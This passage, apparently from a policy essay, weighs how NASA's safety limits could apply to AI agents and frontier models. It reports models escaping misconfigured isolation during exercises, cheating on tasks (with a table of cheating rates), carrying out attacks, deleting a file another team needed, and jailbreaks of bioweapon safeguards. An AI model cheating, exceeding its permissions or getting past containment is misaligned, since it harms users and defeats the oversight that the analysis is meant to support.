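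A practicability duty might not have changed the decision, since the benefit looked small at the time. But it would have required Anthropic to justify rejecting the safer alternative, and because the evidence about laziness was weak, Anthropic would have had a good reason to do those experiments before release.

Isolation is another measure developers can judge without a full risk estimate. Anthropic believes the intrusions would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests how to support confidence in such a barrier without tens of thousands of trials. If engineers are 99.99 per cent sure that the barrier contains no fault that could let a model out, the chance that it fails is at most 1 in 10,000, however long they use it. Failure-free operation can then increase their confidence.

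This argument does not suit a frontier model, though it might suit a simple barrier. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks, so nobody could reasonably assume that such a model is free of faults. The argument for a barrier must also cover the people who set it up, since a configuration error caused the 2026 failures.

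After the plainer instruction, GPT-6 Astra still carried out full attacks in about 8 per cent of the worst scenarios. Even if no further improvement were practicable, someone would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was tolerable before releasing the model.

### A frequent harm and an irreversible one

NASA's scheme works best for AI failures that happen often and do limited damage. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. Such losses can be serious, but a team with a backup could recover.

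Suppose a business that buys agents sets a threshold of 5 per cent and a goal of 1 per cent for cheating. In the table, the rates for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the others come from Gray Swan and Faisal.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Status under the invented limits |
|---|---|---|
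| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Meets the goal |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | In the improvement range |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | In the improvement range |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Above the threshold |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Above the threshold |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Above the threshold |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Above the threshold |

The buyer could refuse the last four models and require regular improvement from the makers of Sol and Fable. It could also measure the safety performance factor itself instead of borrowing NASA's. To do this, it would check a sample of the agents' real work and compare the rate of cheating with the rate in the test. If Astra cheated in 2.4 per cent of real tasks, its factor would be 3 and it would no longer meet the goal. Failures are common enough for the buyer to see within months whether a correction has worked.

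None of this is possible for a catastrophe that would permanently end human control over AI or kill most of humanity. Testers can measure some of the steps that might lead to one. Gray Swan reports that a single attempt to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against helping with biological weapons succeeds 2.9 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, 24 of them would give an attacker about an even chance of getting through at least once. But getting past the safeguards is only one step towards an attack, and nobody can run trials of the whole sequence.

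The case for two limits is also weaker when the harm is irreversible. NASA accepts a higher risk at first because early flights help engineers make later ones safer, but after an irreversible catastrophe nobody would be in a position to use the lesson. Even a small annual risk adds up. If ten models are in service at any time for 50 years, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of causing such a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is about 22 per cent. At 1 in 20,000 per year, it is about 2.5 per cent.

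| Part of NASA's scheme | Frequent, recoverable harm | Irreversible catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a new system | Testers can check it directly | It can state what is tolerable, but tests cannot confirm compliance |
| Stricter goal for later | Suitable | Hard to justify, because the strict limit is needed from the start |
| Safety performance factor | A buyer can measure it | Necessary, but no record exists to set its size |
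| Safety growth | Developers can learn from the failures themselves | They can learn only from near misses and lesser harms |
| Reasonable practicability | Suitable | Suitable for comparing safeguards, but it needs a finite value for the harm or a level of risk at which to stop |
| Acquirer's power to refuse | Buyers can exercise much of it | Only a body acting for the public could exercise it properly |

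For an irreversible catastrophe, the safety case would have to depend mainly on barriers, limits on what the model can reach, and evidence that the model lacks some ability the catastrophe would require. The lack of an ability is the easiest of these to test, but the finding may not hold for the next model, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy. An acquirer that found the safety case unconvincing would have to refuse the model. It could not approve the model provisionally and wait for experience to settle the matter, as NASA can with a capsule in the improvement range.
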